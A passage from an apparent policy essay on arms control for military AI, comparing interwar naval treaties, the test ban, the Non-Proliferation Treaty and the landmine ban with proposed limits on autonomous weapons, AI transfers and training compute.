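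A more practical reason is that the weapons are spreading. Dozens of states fly drones with some autonomy, and the Associated Press reports that humanitarian groups and Pope Leo XIV want rules before such weapons become too common to regulate easily. The convention suits this problem well because its parties include all six states in the table, as well as Ukraine and Pakistan, though not Iran or North Korea. Some states that field drones also want rules. Pakistan, for example, told the review conference that the decision on negotiations would determine whether the convention was credible.

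Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might fall short. A binding protocol remains possible, and 128 states have kept talking during several wars. Brazil had proposed the negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less satisfied, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

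Most of the harsher critics object to the consensus rule more than to the number of states. Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher and founder of the Future of Life Institute, said the rule had produced "an empty agreement". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result cast doubt on whether the present negotiating framework was viable. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere. All three could accept a treaty with a hundred members if no single member could block it.

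Other critics, such as Larsen and Smith, worry about absent powers, and a new voting rule would not address that concern. Even if a hundred governments adopted a strict rule, the three largest military powers could ignore it.

The absence of those powers is the more serious problem, because states can leave a consensus forum but can't make Russia or the United States follow them. How much their absence matters depends on what the wide forum is for. It is poorly suited to bargaining over capabilities that two or three states hold but better suited to agreeing on definitions, so the September report may prove more useful than the November mandate. The United States and Russia both accepted the report's definition of an autonomous weapon, and states that want a stricter agreement elsewhere can start from that text.

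## Which measures need two states, which need many, and how a small agreement grows

Rules that need everyone's consent tend to be weak, so governments that want stronger ones have often started with a smaller group and tried to widen it. Between the world wars, the same three naval powers tried this three times in nine years and succeeded twice.

### The naval conferences

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing to halt battleship construction for ten years and scrap some existing ships. Zagare treats the United States and Britain as the founding coalition and Japan as the outsider. The two countries won Japan over to the 5:5:3 ratio by letting it scrap an older battleship instead of the *Mutsu* and by accepting a ban on new fortifications in parts of the Pacific. According to the historian Tadashi Nakatani, the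 chief Japanese delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, won the ban as compensation for the lower ratio and silenced protests from his own naval officers. France and Italy accepted 1.75 each on the same scale.

Britain had been allied with Japan since 1902 and might have had to take Japan's side in a war with the United States. Under the 5:5:3 ratio, the British and Japanese fleets together would have outnumbered the American one by 8 to 5. The conference replaced the alliance with a promise by Britain, France, Japan and the United States to consult one another in a crisis. Without that change, Washington would have had much less reason to accept the ratio.

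Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, thinks the conference succeeded because the delegates did not attempt too much. They limited the largest ships and tacitly accepted each power's area of dominance. But they left cruisers unlimited, and the navies began to compete in those instead.

Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to negotiate limits on cruisers. Britain wanted many small cruisers with six-inch guns to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted larger ones with eight-inch guns. According to Fanning, British delegates accepted equality with the American navy at some meetings and rejected it at others. The two leading navies never agreed on terms, so there was no agreement for Japan to join. After the talks failed, the US Congress passed its largest naval construction bill in a decade.

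By the London conference of 1930, the United States and Britain had new leaders, Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald. Zagare credits their agreement to a formula for comparing large and small cruisers. Fanning finds that the negotiators never used this formula, the American "yardstick", although it did restart the talks. Hoover overruled his naval advisers and accepted fewer eight-inch cruisers and more six-inch ones. Japan received roughly the 10:7 ratio in smaller warships that it had failed to get for battleships in 1921, so keeping it in the agreement took a larger concession than before.

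The coalition later shrank. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and soon afterwards walked out of a second London conference. Britain and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936, but Fanning concludes that it hardly limited anything. Restraining each other achieved little once Japan could build as many ships as it liked.

*The future of arms control* cites the Washington treaty as a reason to hope that more than two powers can limit their weapons, but adds that all five members had fought on the same side in the First World War. The treaty is therefore better evidence of how two states that start an agreement can attract others than of how two rivals can come to start one.

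### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Although they were rivals, the Cold War superpowers wrote two treaties that most of the world joined. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred other states joined, most of which were not testing nuclear weapons.

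The ban did not cover underground tests, because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would require. The two countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Their tests spread fallout but gave the superpowers little reason to leave the treaty, since the superpowers could meet most of their own needs by testing underground.

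The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew more as Zagare describes, with the founders offering others benefits for joining. American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts in 1967. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The superpowers could also press their allies to join, since many relied on them for protection. The treaty now has about 190 members, though France and China joined only in 1992. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

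The founders had a strong reason to recruit, because the treaty restricted new members much more than it restricted the founders. A limit on spreading dangerous AI models would give its founders the same reason to recruit, but a limit on building such models would not, because it would restrict the United States and China first.

### The landmine ban

In 1996, talks on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, produced only modest restrictions. Canada then invited governments that would accept a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 of them signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

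The treaty still changed a good deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost stopped. American forces hardly used them for more than two decades, although the United States had not joined. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 states bound by the treaty and 31 outside it.

The Mine Ban Treaty did much less to restrain the countries outside it that most wanted mines. Landmine Monitor names Russia and Myanmar as extensive users. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw, each after six months. All five border Russia, and the United Nations reports that they cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it would suspend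 its obligations until the war ended, which the treaty does not allow. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that in December 2025 the US defense secretary ordered a new policy that would permit wider American use.

Five withdrawals out of 166 are only 3 percent of the membership, but they include most of the members that border Russia. A hostile state outside a ban can therefore drive its neighbors to leave while the ban survives elsewhere. *The future of arms control* predicted that a few states next to aggressive powers might leave while membership as a whole stayed fairly stable.

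### Five measures on military AI

How many states a measure needs depends mostly on who can make or use the technology. Polarity matters mainly because it affects how easily those states can be recruited. A single dominant state has much to offer or withhold, but Voeten (2011) argues in *Unipolar politics as usual* that others may have less reason to follow it because they no longer share a threatening rival. In the early 1980s, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted new American missiles although most Germans wanted to postpone them. In 2002, with the Soviet Union gone, Gerhard Schröder opposed the American plan to invade Iraq.

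In a bipolar system, each leading power can press its allies to join an agreement. With several strong powers, states have more partners to choose from, a point the Stimson Center takes from Glenn Snyder's work on alliances. They can therefore demand more in return for joining.

A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear use needs the fewest parties, because a government that honors it is safer from its own errors whatever others do. The United States, Britain and France made such a commitment in 2022, before the American statement with China. Russia is the obvious next member. A state outside the agreement cannot take away this benefit, but it could still start a war by mistake, and members might be tempted to automate in response to its faster missiles. A dominant state's pledge might not persuade weaker nuclear states, which have more reason to automate retaliation if they fear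 a first strike on their leaders.

An agreement to report AI incidents can work between any two governments that want it. Connecting ten states directly to one another would take 45 lines, while connecting them through a shared center would take only ten. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention under which states report nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar center for AI could pass on warnings about accidents in smaller countries. Rivals would probably still want a direct line for private messages.

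The number of states needed to limit transfers depends on who the suppliers are. Two states would be enough for the most capable models, but rules on drones would also have to bind exporters such as Turkey, Israel and Iran. Moodie and Zhang, in *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment*, note that non-state groups already use drones in Syria, Libya and Yemen. One supplier outside an agreement can undo most of it by selling what the members withhold or by publishing a model's weights.

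Rivals have agreed on supply rules before. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to coordinate their rules on nuclear sales. Washington and Beijing share a similar interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but their interests overlap much less when the buyer is an ally of one of them.

| Measure | States needed | What an outsider can undo | Forum if unipolar | Forum if bipolar | Forum if unbalanced multipolar |
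|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Each gains alone; nine for full coverage | Little, unless its weapons cut others' warning time | Leader's pledge, open to others | Joint statement by the two | Statement by the five recognised nuclear powers, plus one by India and Pakistan |
| Notice of AI incidents | Two for each channel | Nothing between members | Center that the leader pays for but does not run | Direct line | Direct line and a shared center |
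| Limits on autonomous weapons | Dozens | Most of the benefit to its neighbors | UN talks with the leader's support | UN talks on a draft from the two | Strict treaty among willing states, weaker rules for the rest |
| Limits on transfers | Two for the best models, all main exporters for drones | Almost everything, if it supplies the same thing | Leader's export controls | Matching controls by the two | Suppliers' group |
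| Limits on training | Two at first, many later | Little at first, almost everything later | Leader's control of chips | Two-state treaty | Two-state core that admits others on a schedule |

### The first hard case: autonomous weapons

Dozens of states can build drones that choose their own targets, so a deal between the United States and China could not be much more than a start.

Willing governments could also follow the example of the landmine ban by leaving the consensus talks in Geneva and writing a treaty that no opponent could block. They already have a definition to work from. In November 2026, 98 states supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, not far short of the 122 that signed the landmine ban in Ottawa.

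However, the states most willing to sign have the least to lose. None of the seven that proposed the negotiations, including Austria and New Zealand, expects a neighbor to invade. Poland or Finland would lose far more from a full ban. Autonomous drones also matter more to armies today than mines did in 1997. Many governments gave up mines when few in Europe expected a land war. Now they see both sides in Ukraine rely on drones every day.

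A narrower treaty would keep more members. A state can promise not to field weapons that target people rather than vehicles, or weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started, even if its enemy makes no such promise. The second rule has some value for the army that follows it, because a weapon nobody can stop may attack its own side.

The treaty could also bind members only toward one another. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical weapons reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. With a similar clause, Poland could join a treaty on autonomous weapons and still prepare to use them against Russia. But Poland would still own the weapons, so the treaty would limit their use without reducing their number.

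Moodie and Zhang consider a working relationship among the great powers necessary, though not sufficient, for any major success in arms control. That is a good reason to continue the Geneva talks, but not to delay other agreements until those talks succeed. The landmine ban left in place the weaker 1996 rules on mines, which the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted. For autonomous weapons, the best available result is probably also a strict treaty for the many states that will accept it and modest rules for the strongest ones.

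This would disappoint anyone who wants to restrain the largest producers. It might also let Russia argue that supporters of a ban have what they want and should stop pressing for more. Still, a treaty among a hundred states could shrink the market for such weapons and make their use more embarrassing, as happened with mines, whereas the consensus rule limits those states to what Russia will accept.

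### The second hard case: training the most capable models

A limit on training can start with two states, but it probably needs more members to last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

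The number of other states that matter depends on how low the limit is. Running at 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 chip performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year. The chips needed to reach a limit within a year are therefore:

chips = limit ÷ (1.25 × 10²²)

Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations would take about 80,000 chips, roughly the estimated capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites. Few other states could do that soon. Breaking a limit of 10²⁴ would take only 80 chips, which a university could own.

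The proposal uses the lower limit. It would also require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule leaves a wide margin. But it would apply to computers in almost every country with a serious research program, and Washington and Beijing could not enforce it by watching only each other.

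A high limit on training computation is easier to check, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also predicts, but it would not work for long if training methods kept improving. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep the same ability out of reach. By then, an agreement that began with two members would need nearly every state to join.

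The proposal tries to slow this process by restricting research as well as computing. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later add other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Many more states would join the agreement without a council seat. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant states could face sanctions. Keeping the council small would make it easier to change the limits as the technology changed.

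This arrangement suits unbalanced multipolarity fairly well. Britain and the United States could not stop Japan from building ships in the 1930s, but the founders of this agreement would have a way to slow other countries, because Washington, with Taiwanese and Dutch help, can delay most countries' access to advanced chips. Restricting access has less effect on chips already in use, and about 18 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is already outside the United States and China.

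The proposal is less convincing about why the others would join. It relies on them signing once they understand the risks better. India has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades because the treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. India could make the same objection to a council that lets two AI leaders write the rules. The proposal's last resort, disrupting dangerous projects in other countries, would also be very risky against a nuclear-armed state.

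A better design would start with a high limit that two states can check, and set dates for lowering it and for adding members to the council. Other states would then know when they would get a say. This would offer less protection at first than the proposal's low limit, but it would need only two governments to begin. Even their consent is far from certain while each fears that the other will gain more.

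### Whether polarity explains the results

Some scholars doubt that the number of poles explains much. Joseph Grieco, who took part in the debate over relative gains, wrote in 2007 that there are "very few empirical or logical grounds" to think polarity affects the chances of war or peace. The Stimson Center quotes him and suggests that polarity matters mainly in combination with other factors. Grieco was writing about war, so his doubt may not apply to treaties, but it is a reason not to read too much into the table's forum columns.

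Charles Glaser argues in *Why unipolarity doesn't matter (much)* (2011) that the distribution of power does not by itself determine whether states are friends or enemies. When he wrote, the European Union had a larger economy than the United States but did not arm against it, because Europeans did not see the United States as a threat. If the European Union became a second pole, Glaser would expect it to obstruct the United States much less than the Soviet Union did. Two bipolar worlds could therefore offer very different prospects for arms control.

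Glaser also denies that cooperation needs a dominant state. He argues that a small group of states may gain enough from a set of rules to create them and let others join later, and he points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from the bipolar Cold War. He thinks military dominance adds little, because threatening a major power with force to make it join would be too dangerous. Van der Horst and Niu, by contrast, think polarity matters a great deal. In *Navigating Multipolarity*, they argue that Cold War-style arms control is increasingly unsuited to a world with more powers, though they also blame new technologies and the breakdown of dialogue.

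The naval conferences are a good test of polarity's effect because the same three powers led all of them. Their relative strength changed little between the 1927 conference, which failed, and the 1930 conference, which succeeded, so polarity cannot explain the difference. Fanning points to new leaders who were keener on an agreement and to Hoover's willingness to overrule his navy. Domestic politics also helps to explain the later collapse, as military influence grew in Japan and voters elsewhere lost interest in disarmament.

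Fanning's comparison of peace groups supports a limited version of this argument. The groups had the most influence in the United States, where Congress debated policy openly, and the least in Japan, where censorship restricted them. But they mattered less than memories of the world war and the wish to save money, and they could not turn public attention into an agreement by themselves.

Perkovich describes similar pressures in Washington. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and presidents often have to promise new weapons or money to win support. Bill Clinton raised funding for the nuclear weapons laboratories to persuade their directors to back a complete ban on nuclear tests. A program for maintaining the arsenal then gave the laboratories $4.5 billion a year, but the directors did not endorse the treaty when they testified in 1999, and the Senate rejected it. A political statement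 on AI does not need Senate approval, but the next president can easily drop it.

What states can agree on also depends on how hostile they are. *The future of arms control* reproduces a scale by the German scholar Harald Müller, in which chronic rivals can improve communication and openness, and limits on forces become possible as relations improve. By this scale, Washington and Beijing are ready to notify each other of incidents but not to limit training. The scale is too strict, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 while they were still rivals. But it is a better guide than the number of poles to what Washington and Beijing might sign next.

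The result for nuclear use holds up best against these objections. A government gains by not letting software launch its nuclear weapons, no matter how many great powers there are or who leads them. The result for incidents holds up almost as well, because two willing governments are enough. But an official who fears embarrassment at home may not send the message.

For autonomous weapons, the conclusion that dozens of states matter also still holds, because it depends on who can build and buy drones. The table's bipolar forum is unsound because it rests on the assumption that the talks would adopt a joint draft from the two leading states. Under the consensus rule, Russia could block that draft whether or not it counts as a great power. The United States has also turned against rules it once accepted, even though the number of poles did not change.

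The result for transfers holds only in part. Suppliers are still the states that matter, but two poles will not necessarily cooperate to keep a technology from others. The Soviet Union and the United States did so with nuclear weapons because both feared new nuclear states. With AI chips, the United States is trying to restrain China itself.

An agreement on training still has to start with the United States and China, because that need depends on their lead in AI, not their rank in the world. Whether they will start depends on their leaders and domestic politics. Polarity matters more when they try to bring in other states. In 1968, West Germany depended on American protection and had few alternatives when Washington wanted it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India today buys weapons from Russia, France and the United States, and neither Washington nor Beijing can simply tell it to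 join.
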